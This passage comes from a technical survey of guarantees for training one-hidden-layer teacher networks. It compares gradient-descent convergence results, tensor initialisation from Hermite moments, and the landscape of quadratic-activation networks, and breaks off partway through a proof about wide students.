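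Zhong and colleagues did not resample in their experiments and reported that the algorithm worked well without it. They used five squared ReLU neurons, a teacher matrix with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, and a step size of 0.02. They varied the input dimension from 10 to 100 and the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000, with ten trials for each combination. A trial succeeded if every neuron's weights were within 1% of the teacher's and every output weight was correct. The smallest sample size at which all ten trials succeeded was roughly proportional to the input dimension, as the theory predicts.

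The experiments used at most 1,000 samples per input dimension, whereas the curvature theorem requires about 10¹² for this teacher, before including its logarithmic factor and unspecified constants.

### Curvature over the whole neighbourhood at once

To reuse data, a proof must show that one training set gives good curvature at every point of the neighbourhood simultaneously. Fu and colleagues do this for a classification problem. The teacher's output is the average of k sigmoid neurons,

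H(W⋆, x) = (1/k) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ⋆·x),

which lies between 0 and 1. Each label is a biased coin toss that equals 1 with probability H(W⋆, x) and 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the student assigns to the observed label.

The curvature of this loss follows from the squared-loss calculation. At the teacher's weights, the curvature of the population loss in a direction u = (u₁, …, uₖ) is

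(1/k²) E[(Σᵢ φ′(wᵢ⋆·x)(uᵢ·x))² / (H(1 − H))].

Since H(1 − H) is at most 1/4, this is at least 4/k² times the corresponding squared-loss curvature, and the lower bound ρ(σₖ)/(κ²λ) carries over. In this setting, ρ requires only the first two of its three expressions. Dividing by H(1 − H) causes a problem elsewhere, because the quotient can become very large when the output is close to 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues control it by assuming that every teacher weight vector has length at most one.

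Their Theorem 1 requires

n ≥ c₁ d k⁵ log² d · (κ²λ/ρ(σₖ))².

With probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰, the Hessian of the empirical loss then has all its eigenvalues between a constant times ρ(σₖ)/(k²κ²λ) and another constant, at every W with

‖W − W⋆‖_F ≤ c₂ ρ(σₖ)/(√k κ²λ).

The proof uses a covering argument, adapted from work by Mei, Bai and Montanari. It places a finite grid of points in the neighbourhood so that every W is within a small distance ε of a grid point. It then bounds three differences:

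1. between the empirical Hessian at W and at the nearest grid point;
2. between the empirical and population Hessians at that grid point;
3. between the population Hessian at the grid point and at W.

Because the sigmoid is smooth, a fine enough grid makes the first and third differences small. The second difference must be small at all grid points at once. The logarithm of the number of points can be as large as dk log(3r/ε), where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. With d = 100 inputs, k = 5 neurons and r/ε = 1,000, the grid may have about 10¹⁷³⁹ points.

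This works because the chance of a large error at any one grid point falls exponentially with n, so a sample size of order dk, up to logarithms, is enough to make a large error unlikely at every point. The resulting bound on the difference between the two Hessians is of order √(dk log n/n) over the whole neighbourhood. Requiring this bound to be smaller than the curvature, which is of order ρ/(k²κ²λ), gives the factor k⁵(κ²λ/ρ)² in the sample size.

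The same grid would not work with the bound of Zhong and colleagues. Their failure probability at each point is d^(−Ω(t)), so for the bound to hold at every grid point, t would have to grow almost in proportion to dk. The sample size they require also grows at least linearly in t, so it would be of order d² or more, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Where gradient descent ends up when labels are random

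Coin-toss labels change the destination. The teacher's weights minimise the population loss, but they generally do not minimise the loss on a finite sample, because the observed labels deviate from their probabilities by chance. Theorem 2 of Fu and colleagues shows that the neighbourhood contains exactly one point Ŵ where the gradient of the empirical loss is zero, and that

‖Ŵ − W⋆‖_F ≤ C · (k^(9/4) κ²λ/ρ(σₖ)) · √(d log n/n).

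The derivation takes a few lines. Let δ = Ŵ − W⋆, and let m be the lower curvature bound. Since Ŵ minimises the empirical loss in the neighbourhood, its loss is no higher than the teacher's. A second-order expansion around W⋆ then gives

(m/2)‖δ‖_F² ≤ ‖∇fₙ(W⋆)‖ ‖δ‖_F,

so ‖δ‖_F is at most 2‖∇fₙ(W⋆)‖/m. The gradient at the teacher is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size is at most of order √(d√k log n/n). Dividing by the curvature gives the stated distance.

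Gradient descent with a small enough constant step size converges linearly to Ŵ from any start in the neighbourhood. The total error therefore combines an optimisation error, the distance from the current iterate to Ŵ, and a statistical error, the distance from Ŵ to W⋆. The optimisation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while the statistical error depends only on the data. Once the optimisation error is the smaller of the two, further steps bring little benefit. A hundred times more data reduces the bound on the statistical error about tenfold, and gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps to reduce the optimisation error by the same factor.

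Fu and colleagues tested both claims on networks with three neurons. For input dimensions of 15, 20 and 25, they ran gradient descent on 50 training sets, using 20 random starts near the teacher for each set and up to 3,500 steps per run. With enough samples, the runs on a given training set nearly always ended at the same point, to within a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. In a second experiment, with dimensions of 20, 35 and 50, they started within 10% of the teacher's weights and averaged the error over 100 runs. The error decreased as the sample size grew, roughly as predicted.

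The sufficient sample size is again very large. For three perpendicular neurons of length one, ρ is about 0.0021, so the sufficient size is about 50 million times c₁ d log² d.

### ReLU neurons and noisy labels

The covering argument for the Hessian does not work for the ReLU because the empirical loss has kinks. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) compares gradients instead. The teacher has k ReLU neurons, all with output weight 1, and each label includes independent noise with mean zero. The noise level ν limits how often large noise values occur, and for Gaussian noise it is proportional to the standard deviation. The loss is the squared error on one fixed training set.

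The population loss has no such kinks, and Zhang and colleagues show that all eigenvalues of its Hessian are at least μ, a constant times 1/(λκ²), whenever

‖W − W⋆‖_F ≤ c σₖ/(λκ³k²).

This radius shrinks like 1/λ, whereas that of Zhong and colleagues shrinks like 1/λ². The improvement comes from Safran and Shamir's result that the population Hessian changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, rather than to the square root of that distance.

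The remaining step is to show that the gradient of the empirical loss is close to that of the population loss. Lemma 5.3 bounds the difference, at all points of the neighbourhood simultaneously, by

δ = c k^(5/2) √(d log n/n) · (‖W⋆‖_F + ν).

Convergence then follows from a small change to the contraction argument. With Δ = W − W⋆ as before, the population gradient equals HΔ, where H has eigenvalues of at least μ, and the empirical gradient equals HΔ + e for some error e of size at most δ. If the step size η is no larger than the inverse of the greatest curvature, the new distance satisfies

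‖Δ − η(HΔ + e)‖_F ≤ (1 − ημ)‖Δ‖_F + ηδ.

While the distance is much larger than δ/μ, the first term dominates and the distance shrinks by nearly a fixed factor per step. Near δ/μ the error e can cancel the progress, and the guarantee stops improving. Zhang and colleagues carry out the calculation for squared distances. Their Theorem 4.2 states that after T steps, with probability at least 1 − c₅/d¹⁰,

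‖W_T − W⋆‖_F² ≤ (1 − c₃η/(λκ²))^T ‖W₀ − W⋆‖_F² + c₄ λ²κ⁴k⁵ (d log n/n)(‖W⋆‖_F² + ν²).

The last term is the statistical error floor. It must be smaller than the squared radius, or the weights could leave the neighbourhood. This condition determines the required sample size, which is of order

d λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹ (‖W⋆‖_F² + ν²)/σₖ²,

times a logarithm. The price of reusing data with ReLU neurons is therefore a much steeper dependence on the number of neurons and on λ.

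The printed proof of the gradient bound has an error in its covering argument, which involves bounding how many samples fall between the hyperplanes of a weight vector and its nearest grid point. Zhang and colleagues calculate this probability for one fixed weight vector, but the bound must hold for all weight vectors at once. Counting the samples close to each grid point's hyperplane, and then allowing for the number of grid points, fixes the proof. This changes the result by logarithmic factors at most.

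### How much of the error floor is real?

With noisy labels, some error floor is unavoidable. Even ordinary linear regression with d unknown coefficients has a squared error of order d/n times the noise variance. Zhang and colleagues' floor has the same dependence on d and n, apart from the logarithm, so reaching a squared error of ε requires a sample size of order d/ε. A remark after their theorem gives a total sample size that grows only as log(1/ε), which contradicts the theorem's floor.

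The floor in the theorem remains even when the labels are noiseless, because it contains ‖W⋆‖_F² as well as ν². The ‖W⋆‖_F² term comes from the method of proof. At W = W⋆ the student matches every noiseless label, so the empirical and population gradients are both zero. The proof splits each gradient into a student part and a teacher part and bounds their sampling errors separately, so the bound does not account for the fact that these errors cancel at W⋆. With noiseless labels, a bound on the gradient error that shrank in proportion to the distance from W⋆ would remove the floor.

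Zhang and colleagues' experiments agree with this reading. They used five ReLU neurons and a teacher matrix with singular values between 1 and 2. In a noiseless run with 10 input dimensions, 5,000 samples and a step size of 0.5, the empirical loss eventually fell at a linear rate. This run used 500 samples per input dimension, whereas the theorem requires at least 250 billion for this kind of teacher, ignoring its constant and logarithmic factors.

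They also measured how often gradient descent recovered the teacher to within a relative error of 10⁻³, for input dimensions of 20, 50 and 100. The required sample size was proportional to the input dimension. When they added Gaussian noise to the labels, with input dimensions of 10, 25 and 50, the average error depended mainly on n/d, as the theorem predicts.

### The three guarantees compared

The table omits unspecified constants. The entry for Zhong and colleagues assumes output weights of ±1 and an activation with bounded slope, such as the sigmoid. It measures the starting distance by the largest singular value of W₀ − W⋆, while the other two entries use the Frobenius norm. The factor τ comes from the curvature theorem, where it accounts for changes in the lengths of the weight vectors.

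| | Zhong and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared | Cross-entropy | Squared |
| Activation | Smooth | Sigmoid | ReLU |
| Labels | Noiseless | Random, 0 or 1 | Teacher's output plus noise |
| Data | Fresh batch for every step | Reused | Reused |
| Starting distance | ρ²‖W⋆‖/(k²κ⁵λ²) | ρ/(√k κ²λ) | σₖ/(k²κ³λ) |
| Samples | d k²κ⁸λ²τ/ρ² per step, times logarithms | d log² d · k⁵κ⁴λ²/ρ² in total | d k⁹κ¹⁰λ⁴(‖W⋆‖_F² + ν²)/σₖ² in total, times a logarithm |
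| Final distance to teacher | Tends to zero as steps and batches are added | k^(9/4)κ²λ/ρ · √(d log n/n) | k^(5/2)κ²λ · √(d log n/n) · √(‖W⋆‖_F² + ν²) |

All three sample sizes are linear in d up to logarithmic factors and grow at least as fast as λ², which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The rows for starting distance and sample size can't be used to rank the methods, because the hidden constants and the networks differ. For example, Fu and colleagues average their neurons' outputs, while Zhang and colleagues add them.

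None of the three theorems covers smooth neurons trained with the squared loss on reused data. For that loss, Fu and colleagues cite Oymak's 2018 proof that projected gradient descent converges linearly from a nearby start for activations with bounded second derivatives. This variant of gradient descent moves the weights back into a permitted set after each step.

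## How does tensor initialisation find a nearby start?

The convergence theorems assume a starting point close to the teacher's weights. Tensor initialisation computes such a point from averages over the training data, without minimising the loss. It depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian.

### Moments that contain the teacher's directions

The simplest such average is E[yx], the correlation between the label and each input coordinate. With a single teacher neuron, this vector lies along the neuron's weight vector, because the part of the input perpendicular to the weight vector doesn't affect the label. With several neurons, it is a weighted sum of their directions, which doesn't determine the individual directions. Zhong and colleagues therefore also correlate the label with products of two, three and four input coordinates.

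They build these products from Hermite polynomials, which are powers of z with lower-order terms subtracted so that polynomials of different order are uncorrelated when z is a standard normal number:

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = z² − 1, h₃(z) = z³ − 3z, h₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a vector x, the counterpart of h₂ is the matrix xxᵀ − I, which gives the second moment

M₂ = E[y(xxᵀ − I)].

To see what M₂ contains, take one neuron whose weight vector has length ℓ and direction w̄, where w̄ has length one. Split the input into x = zw̄ + x⊥. Here z = w̄·x is a standard normal number, and x⊥ is perpendicular to w̄ and independent of z. Then

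xxᵀ − I = (z² − 1)w̄w̄ᵀ + z(w̄x⊥ᵀ + x⊥w̄ᵀ) + (x⊥x⊥ᵀ − (I − w̄w̄ᵀ)).

When we multiply this by the neuron's output φ(ℓz) and average, the middle term vanishes because x⊥ has mean zero, and the last term vanishes because x⊥x⊥ᵀ has mean I − w̄w̄ᵀ. This leaves E[φ(ℓz)(z² − 1)] w̄w̄ᵀ.

The same argument works for the other orders. Let ℓᵢ and w̄ᵢ be the length and direction of the i-th teacher neuron, and let mⱼ(ℓ) = E[φ(ℓz)hⱼ(z)]. Adding up the neurons gives

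Mⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ⋆ mⱼ(ℓᵢ) w̄ᵢ^(⊗j) for j = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The symbol w̄^(⊗j) stands for the j-fold product of w̄ with itself. For j = 3 it is a d × d × d array, called a third-order tensor, whose entry at position (a, b, c) is the product of the a-th, b-th and c-th entries of w̄. The corresponding entry of M₃ is the average of y times

xₐx_b x_c − xₐδ_bc − x_bδ_ac − x_cδ_ab,

where δ_bc is 1 if b = c and 0 otherwise. For M₄, the product of four inputs has six correction terms with two inputs each and three constant ones. The definition that Zhong and colleagues print counts the three constant terms twice, but their formula for m₄ and their proofs use the correct count.

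### Which moments vanish

Some activations have no correlation with some of the Hermite polynomials, and the corresponding moments are zero whatever the teacher's weights are.

| Activation | m₁(ℓ) | m₂(ℓ) | m₃(ℓ) | m₄(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50ℓ | 0.40ℓ | 0 | −0.40ℓ |
| Squared ReLU | 0.80ℓ² | ℓ² | 0.80ℓ² | 0 |
| tanh, sigmoid | positive | 0 | negative | 0 |
| z² | 0 | 2ℓ² | 0 | 0 |

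The zeros follow from symmetry and orthogonality. The ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2. The linear part is correlated only with h₁, and |z| is even, so neither is correlated with the odd polynomial h₃. The squared ReLU equals z²/2 + z|z|/2. The quadratic part is uncorrelated with h₄ because h₄ is orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree, and z|z| is uncorrelated with h₄ because z|z| is odd and h₄ is even.

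The method needs one non-zero matrix, called P₂, and one non-zero third-order tensor, called P₃. For the squared ReLU these are simply M₂ and M₃. For the ReLU, M₃ is zero, so Zhong and colleagues reduce M₄ to third order. They pick a random vector α, multiply M₄ by it along one index and sum, which gives

P₃ = Σᵢ vᵢ⋆ m₄(ℓᵢ) (α·w̄ᵢ) w̄ᵢ^(⊗3).

This tensor contains the same directions with different coefficients. For tanh, M₂ is zero, so the same step turns M₃ into a matrix. For z², both M₃ and M₄ are zero, so the method can find the span of the teacher's weight vectors but not the individual vectors.

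### Why a matrix is not enough

M₂ is much easier to estimate than M₃, but it doesn't determine the teacher's directions unless they are known to be perpendicular. Suppose there are two inputs and two neurons with directions 60 degrees apart, w̄₁ = (1, 0) and w̄₂ = (1/2, √3/2), each with coefficient 1. Their matrix is

w̄₁w̄₁ᵀ + w̄₂w̄₂ᵀ = (3/2)bbᵀ + (1/2)ccᵀ,

where b points halfway between the two neurons and c is perpendicular to b. The matrix is therefore the same for this teacher as for a teacher with neurons along b and c. Computing its eigenvectors gives b and c, and neither is close to w̄₁ or w̄₂.

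A third-order tensor removes this ambiguity. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the teacher's directions, and assume that d = k and A is invertible. Multiplying P₃ by a vector a along one index gives a matrix of the form A Dₐ Aᵀ, where Dₐ is diagonal and its i-th entry is proportional to a·w̄ᵢ. A second vector b gives A D_b Aᵀ. Then

(A Dₐ Aᵀ)(A D_b Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A Dₐ D_b⁻¹ A⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of A, and its eigenvalues are the ratios (a·w̄ᵢ)/(b·w̄ᵢ), which are distinct for almost every a and b. The tensor therefore determines every direction up to sign, even if the directions are not perpendicular.

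Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, give the same reason for using tensors to train networks. They add that a d × d matrix has rank at most d, so matrix factorisation cannot separate more than d neurons.

### The algorithm step by step

The initialisation algorithm of Zhong and colleagues has five steps.

1. **Split the data.** Three separate parts of the training set serve for the next three estimates, so that the errors in one estimate are independent of the samples in the next.

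2. **Find the subspace.** The first part gives an estimate of P₂. Its k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value approximately span the same k-dimensional space as the teacher's weight vectors. They form the columns of a d × k matrix V.

3. **Project and estimate the tensor.** The second part gives an estimate of the k × k × k tensor R₃ = Σᵢ cᵢ (Vᵀw̄ᵢ)^(⊗3), where the cᵢ are the coefficients of P₃. For the squared ReLU, this only takes the third-order Hermite products of the projected inputs Vᵀx, which are k independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm never forms the d × d × d tensor.

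4. **Decompose the tensor.** This yields k vectors ûᵢ, each close to Vᵀw̄ᵢ or its negative. Multiplying by V turns them back into directions in the original d-dimensional space.

5. **Recover lengths and signs.** The third part gives estimates of two lower-order moments, which determine the length of each weight vector, its sign and the sign of its output weight.

The second step uses the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a set of vectors V by the matrix until they line up with the dominant eigenvectors. P₂ can have negative eigenvalues because output weights can be −1, so the algorithm runs the power method on both CI + P₂ and CI − P₂ for a large constant C and keeps the k best of the 2k resulting vectors. It also avoids computing P₂. When P₂ = M₂, the product with V is the average of y(x(xᵀV) − V) over the samples, which takes on the order of ndk operations per iteration instead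 of the nd² needed to build the matrix.

For the fourth step, Zhong and colleagues use an algorithm from *Tensor Factorization via Matrix Factorization* (Kuleshov, Chaganty and Liang, 2015). It multiplies the tensor by many random vectors, which gives many matrices of the form A D Aᵀ with the same A. It then searches for a single change of coordinates that makes all of them as close to diagonal as possible. Two matrices would be enough for an exact tensor, but with sampling noise, two eigenvalue ratios can be almost equal, which makes the corresponding eigenvectors very inaccurate. Using many matrices makes it unlikely that the same pair of neurons is hard to separate in all of them. A second round repeats the procedure with better vectors, computed from the first round's result.

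Kuleshov and colleagues prove their error bound for the best possible change of coordinates, but their search for it can stop at a local minimum when the directions are not perpendicular. They describe the search's global convergence as an open question. Zhong and colleagues apply the bound in their proof as if the search always succeeded. The two-matrix eigenvector calculation needs no search, so it could close this gap in the proof, although it is more sensitive to noise.

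The fifth step is easiest to follow for the squared ReLU. Let sᵢ be +1 if Vûᵢ points along w̄ᵢ and −1 if it points the opposite way. The algorithm solves two linear least-squares problems:

- Writing M₁ as Σᵢ zᵢVûᵢ gives zᵢ ≈ 0.80 sᵢvᵢ⋆ℓᵢ².
- Writing the projected M₂ as Σᵢ rᵢûᵢûᵢᵀ gives rᵢ ≈ vᵢ⋆ℓᵢ², because the unknown sign appears twice and cancels.

The sign of rᵢ is therefore the output weight, and comparing it with the sign of zᵢ gives sᵢ. For instance, if rᵢ = 4 and zᵢ = −3.2, the output weight is +1, Vûᵢ points the wrong way and the weight vector has length 2. Since vᵢ⋆ can only be +1 or −1, a moderately accurate estimate recovers it exactly.

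### How projection reduces the dependence on dimension

With 100 inputs and 5 neurons, the full tensor has a million entries and the projected one has 125. Zhong and colleagues put the sample size for estimating the full tensor to within an error of ε at order d³/ε². After projection, the required sample sizes are, up to logarithms and conditioning factors,

- d/ε² for the matrix P₂;
- k²/ε² for the tensor R₃;
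- d/ε² for the moments in the last step.

The total is linear in d because only the subspace has to be found in d dimensions, and a matrix is enough for that. The tensor is needed only to tell the neurons apart within the subspace. (The paper's main discussion gives k³ for this small tensor, but the lemma it proves gives k².)

Part of the reduction from d³ to d comes from sharper analysis, since the calculation that gives k² for the small tensor would give d² for the full one. Projection accounts for the rest, from d² to d.

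The d³ figure comes from Janzamin and colleagues, who introduced tensor decomposition as a complete training method for networks with one hidden layer. They multiply the label by the third-order score function S₃(x) = −∇³p(x)/p(x), where p is the probability density of the inputs. Integration by parts gives

E[y S₃(x)] = E[∇³f(x)],

where f is here the teacher's output as a function of x. Differentiating φ(wᵢ⋆·x) three times produces three copies of wᵢ⋆, so the right-hand side is again a weighted sum of threefold products. For standard Gaussian inputs, S₃ is exactly the third-order Hermite product, and the method starts from the same M₃. It decomposes the full d × d × d tensor, then estimates the neurons' biases with a Fourier method and the output weights by linear regression. For Gaussian inputs, the leading terms of its sample requirement are

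n ≥ (k d³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix.

This older method is more general in several ways. It allows any known smooth input density, handles biases and, with higher-order moments, can separate up to about d² neurons. But it requires E[φ‴] to be non-zero for every neuron, which rules out ReLU neurons without biases. It also relies on the tensor for its final accuracy, so the number of samples it needs grows like 1/ε², and reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes 10,000 times as many. Zhong and colleagues use the tensor only to reach the region where gradient descent converges. From there, the same improvement roughly doubles the number of gradient descent steps.

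When the activation needs the random vector α, Zhong and colleagues derive linear dependence on d by treating α·w̄ᵢ as a constant. But for a random unit vector in d dimensions this product is typically about 1/√d, and their sample bounds are inversely proportional to its square. For the ReLU, this raises the number of samples needed for the small tensor from order k² to order dk², which is still linear in d. For tanh and the sigmoid, α already enters the matrix P₂, and the number of samples needed to estimate it rises from order d to order d². The squared ReLU is unaffected because it doesn't need α. Choosing α inside the estimated subspace would avoid the extra factor for the ReLU. For tanh and the sigmoid, the direction of M₁ would usually be a better choice than a random one.

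### The guarantees

Theorem 5.6 of Zhong and colleagues covers the initialisation alone. The activation must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. It must also have suitable non-zero moments, as the ReLU, leaky ReLU and squared ReLU do. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

n ≥ (d/ε²) · poly(t, k, κ, log d),

then with probability at least 1 − d^(−Ω(t)) the algorithm returns every output weight exactly, and hidden weights W₀ with

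‖W₀ − W⋆‖_F ≤ ε · poly(k, κ) · ‖W⋆‖_F.

The running time is of order ndk, up to logarithms.

Theorem 6.1 combines this start with gradient descent on fresh batches. The initial error only has to be smaller than the radius of the strongly convex neighbourhood, which depends on k and the conditioning of the teacher but not on d or the final accuracy. The cost of the tensor step is therefore fixed, and only the number of gradient steps grows as the target error shrinks. With

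n ≥ d log(1/ε) · poly(log d, t, k, λ)

samples in total and a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), the final weights satisfy ‖W_T − W⋆‖_F ≤ ε‖W⋆‖_F and the output weights are exact, again with probability at least 1 − d^(−Ω(t)). The running time is nd times a polynomial in k, λ and log d.

The combined theorem, Theorem 6.1, needs an activation that is homogeneous for the tensor step and smooth for gradient descent. A homogeneous activation is a multiple of |z|^q on each side of zero. Its second derivative is proportional to |z|^(q−2), which is bounded everywhere only if q = 2. The remaining case, q = 1, gives the linear function or a function with a kink, such as the ReLU. Since the activation must also be non-decreasing, it has to equal az² for positive inputs and −bz² for negative ones, with a and b non-negative and not both zero. The theorem therefore covers only the squared ReLU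 and its two-sided variants.

Two later papers extend the combination to more common activations. Fu and colleagues use the tensor start for their sigmoid classification problem. Each label is randomly 0 or 1, but the average label for a given input is still the teacher's output, so the moments have the same form. The sigmoid is not homogeneous, and its m₁(ℓ) is not a simple power of the length ℓ. Fu and colleagues instead require the first non-zero mⱼ to be strictly monotone near each teacher neuron's length, with a slope bounded away from zero. The algorithm can then estimate mⱼ(ℓᵢ) and invert mⱼ to get ℓᵢ. It doesn't have to find the output weights, which are all 1/k.

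For the sigmoid, m₁(ℓ) rises steadily from 0 but levels off just below 0.40, so a small error in the moment leads to a large error in the length of a long weight vector. In their setting the teacher's weight vectors have length at most one, where the curve is still steep. They state a sample requirement that is linear in d, but their proof takes the estimation of directions from Zhong and colleagues, which treats α·w̄ᵢ as a constant.

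Zhang and colleagues use tensor initialisation for their ReLU networks. They quote its guarantee as a lemma and apply it to noisy labels, although the original proof assumes noiseless ones. The extension should be routine, because independent noise with mean zero is uncorrelated with any function of the input. It therefore leaves the moments unchanged and only increases the error in estimating them from samples.

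### Experiments

Zhong and colleagues tested the tensor initialisation on the same squared ReLU networks, dimensions and sample sizes as in their recovery experiment, using 100 random projections in the decomposition. They measured the relative error of the worst-estimated neuron, averaged over ten trials. At a fixed dimension d, the error fell as the sample size grew, and the sample size needed for a given error was roughly proportional to d. For some combinations, the initialisation gave the wrong number of positive output weights in at least one of the ten trials.

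In another experiment they compared three ways of starting gradient descent, with d = 10, k = 5 and n = 10,000:

| Start | Weights that gradient descent trains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor method for hidden and output weights | Hidden only | Fastest convergence |
| Random hidden and output weights | Both | No convergence, even with more steps |
| Random hidden weights, correct output weights | Hidden only | Slower, but linear once the loss was small |

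Both of the last two runs started from random hidden weights, but only the run with the correct output weights converged. The signs of the output weights plausibly explain the difference. A squared ReLU is never negative, so a student neuron whose output weight has the wrong sign cannot match any teacher neuron until that weight passes through zero. If the five output signs are random in both teacher and student, the two networks have the same number of positive signs only about a quarter of the time. The comparison covers a single small network, so it doesn't show how often either random start succeeds.

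Gradient descent also seems to converge from much farther away than the theory guarantees. For this teacher, the curvature theorem covers starting errors up to about one seven-millionth of the size of W⋆, times an unspecified constant. With 10 inputs and 10,000 samples, a typical statistical error is of order √(d/n), or about 3%. Unless the constant is enormous, gradient descent started well outside that range and still converged.

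*Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) shows the same gap directly for quadratic activations, with a start computed from the second moment. Recovery rose from 2 of 16 trials to all 16 when the sample size quadrupled. But the start was never inside the proven neighbourhood at any sample size tested, up to 608.

### Practical limits and recent work

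The method requires a known input distribution, because the Hermite corrections subtract exactly what a standard Gaussian would contribute. Suppose the teacher has five perpendicular squared ReLU neurons of length one, with output weights of 1. Suppose also that one input that doesn't affect the label has variance 2 instead of 1. That input adds an eigenvalue to M₂ equal to the average label, which is 2.5, while each true direction has an eigenvalue of 1. The power method would therefore pick the irrelevant input first and leave out one of the teacher's directions. If the inputs are Gaussian with an unknown covariance, Zhong and colleagues suggest estimating the covariance and rescaling the inputs, which loses some accuracy. For other distributions, the score functions of Janzamin and colleagues require the density, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

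The required sample size also grows steeply as the teacher's conditioning worsens. The radius of the neighbourhood shrinks like 1/λ², and the tensor step needs a sample size proportional to the inverse square of the starting error, so the shrinking radius contributes a factor of λ⁴. Even for perpendicular directions, the decomposition theorem of Kuleshov and colleagues requires at least 2,500 random projections, times a logarithmic factor, whereas the experiments used 100.

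Practitioners start from random weights, which require no knowledge of the input distribution or of a teacher network. Tensor initialisation therefore mainly shows that an efficient algorithm exists for this problem, and doesn't explain why ordinary training succeeds.

The survey *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later extension of moment methods to ReLU networks with biases, which decomposes the network's Hermite moments under Gaussian inputs. A teacher with few neurons is also an example of a multi-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through a few projections. *The Generative Leap* (2025) studies how many samples efficient algorithms need to learn such models from Gaussian inputs, and *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) studies sharp thresholds for methods based on eigenvectors.

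Researchers also still compute a start from moments and then refine it. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) analyses gradient descent from an eigenvector-based start when the label depends on a single projection. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) uses the decomposition of Kuleshov and colleagues to separate time series that come from several linear systems, then refines the result with an iterative likelihood method.

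The same moments can also help analyse training from a random start. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) describes the student and the target by their moment tensors. Hermite polynomials of different orders are uncorrelated, so the population squared loss is a sum of squared differences between the student's and the target's moments, one for each order. Gradient descent on this loss therefore fits the moments that tensor initialisation estimates, but it fits all orders at once and never computes the moments explicitly.

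## What changes when the activation is quadratic?

The curvature theorem of Zhong and colleagues excludes the quadratic activation φ(z) = z². With two or more quadratic neurons of equal output weight, the loss has flat directions at every minimum, even when the student and teacher have the same width and the data are unlimited. These directions are harmless because moving along them changes the weights but not the network's output. Gradient descent still converges linearly from a nearby start, and if the student is wide enough, every local minimum is global.

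### From neurons to a matrix

Suppose that all output weights are 1, and let U be the d × m matrix whose columns are the student's weight vectors. The student's output is

(w₁·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)² = ‖Uᵀx‖² = xᵀQx, where Q = UUᵀ.

The matrix Q has no negative eigenvalues and has rank at most m. The teacher's matrix Q⋆ = W⋆W⋆ᵀ also has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most k. Each label y = xᵀQ⋆x is a linear function of the entries of Q⋆, so training the student means recovering a low-rank matrix from n linear measurements. *Nonconvex Matrix Factorization from Rank-One Measurements* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lists other problems of this form, including phase retrieval, the case k = 1, where the task is to recover a signal from intensities such as those in X-ray crystallography.

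The output depends on U only through Q = UUᵀ. If R is an orthogonal m × m matrix (a rotation or reflection), then (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ, so U and UR compute the same function. For example, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute x₁² + x₂², the squared length of the input, and so does any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors. A quadratic teacher therefore has a continuous family of solutions, whereas a ReLU teacher with k perpendicular weight vectors has k! isolated solutions when the student also has k neurons.

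When the student and teacher both have k neurons and the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent, the population loss is zero exactly at the matrices W⋆R, where R is a k×k orthogonal matrix. These matrices form a curved set of dimension k(k−1)/2, so with five neurons the Hessian at each of them has ten zero eigenvalues. With one neuron, only the sign of the weight vector can change, so the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

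In the two-neuron example, the Hessian of the population loss at the teacher's weights has eigenvalues 0, 8, 8 and 16. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction u₁ = (0, 1), u₂ = (−1, 0), which rotates both neurons together. The loss is not even convex near the teacher. It is zero at the teacher's weights and at a copy rotated by an angle θ, so convexity would require it to be zero halfway between them, but there it is 4 sin⁴(θ/2).

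The quantity ρ from the curvature theorem detects the problem. For φ(z) = z² the slope is 2z, so α₀ = α₂ = 0, α₁ = 2σ, β₀ = 4σ² and β₂ = 12σ². The three expressions in ρ are then

β₀ − α₀² − α₁² = 0, β₂ − α₁² − α₂² = 8σ², α₀α₂ − α₁² = −4σ².

Their minimum is −4σ², although Zhong and colleagues give ρ as zero. The theorem does not apply with either value, but the zero is the one that matters for curvature. It multiplies the off-diagonal entries of the matrix P in their proof, and when the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular, a small rotation changes only those entries.

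### Why wide students have no bad local minima

The squared loss is a complicated function of the weights but a simple one of Q. It is a convex quadratic, and its gradient with respect to Q is the symmetric matrix

G = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where rᵢ is the student's error on sample i. If G = 0, no symmetric matrix fits the data better than Q, so no student does either.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues use this to prove a global result for arbitrary inputs and labels (their Theorem 2.1). If the student has at least 2d neurons and its output weights are fixed, with at least d positive and at least d negative, then every local minimum of the training loss is global, and every other critical point has a direction of negative curvature. The proof shows that G = 0 at any critical point without negative curvature.

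With output weights vᵢ, the student's matrix is Q = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, and the gradient with respect to neuron i is 2vᵢGwᵢ. At a critical point, therefore, Gwᵢ = 0 for every neuron with a non-zero output weight.

1. If the positive neurons span all d dimensions, or the negative ones do, then G = 0.
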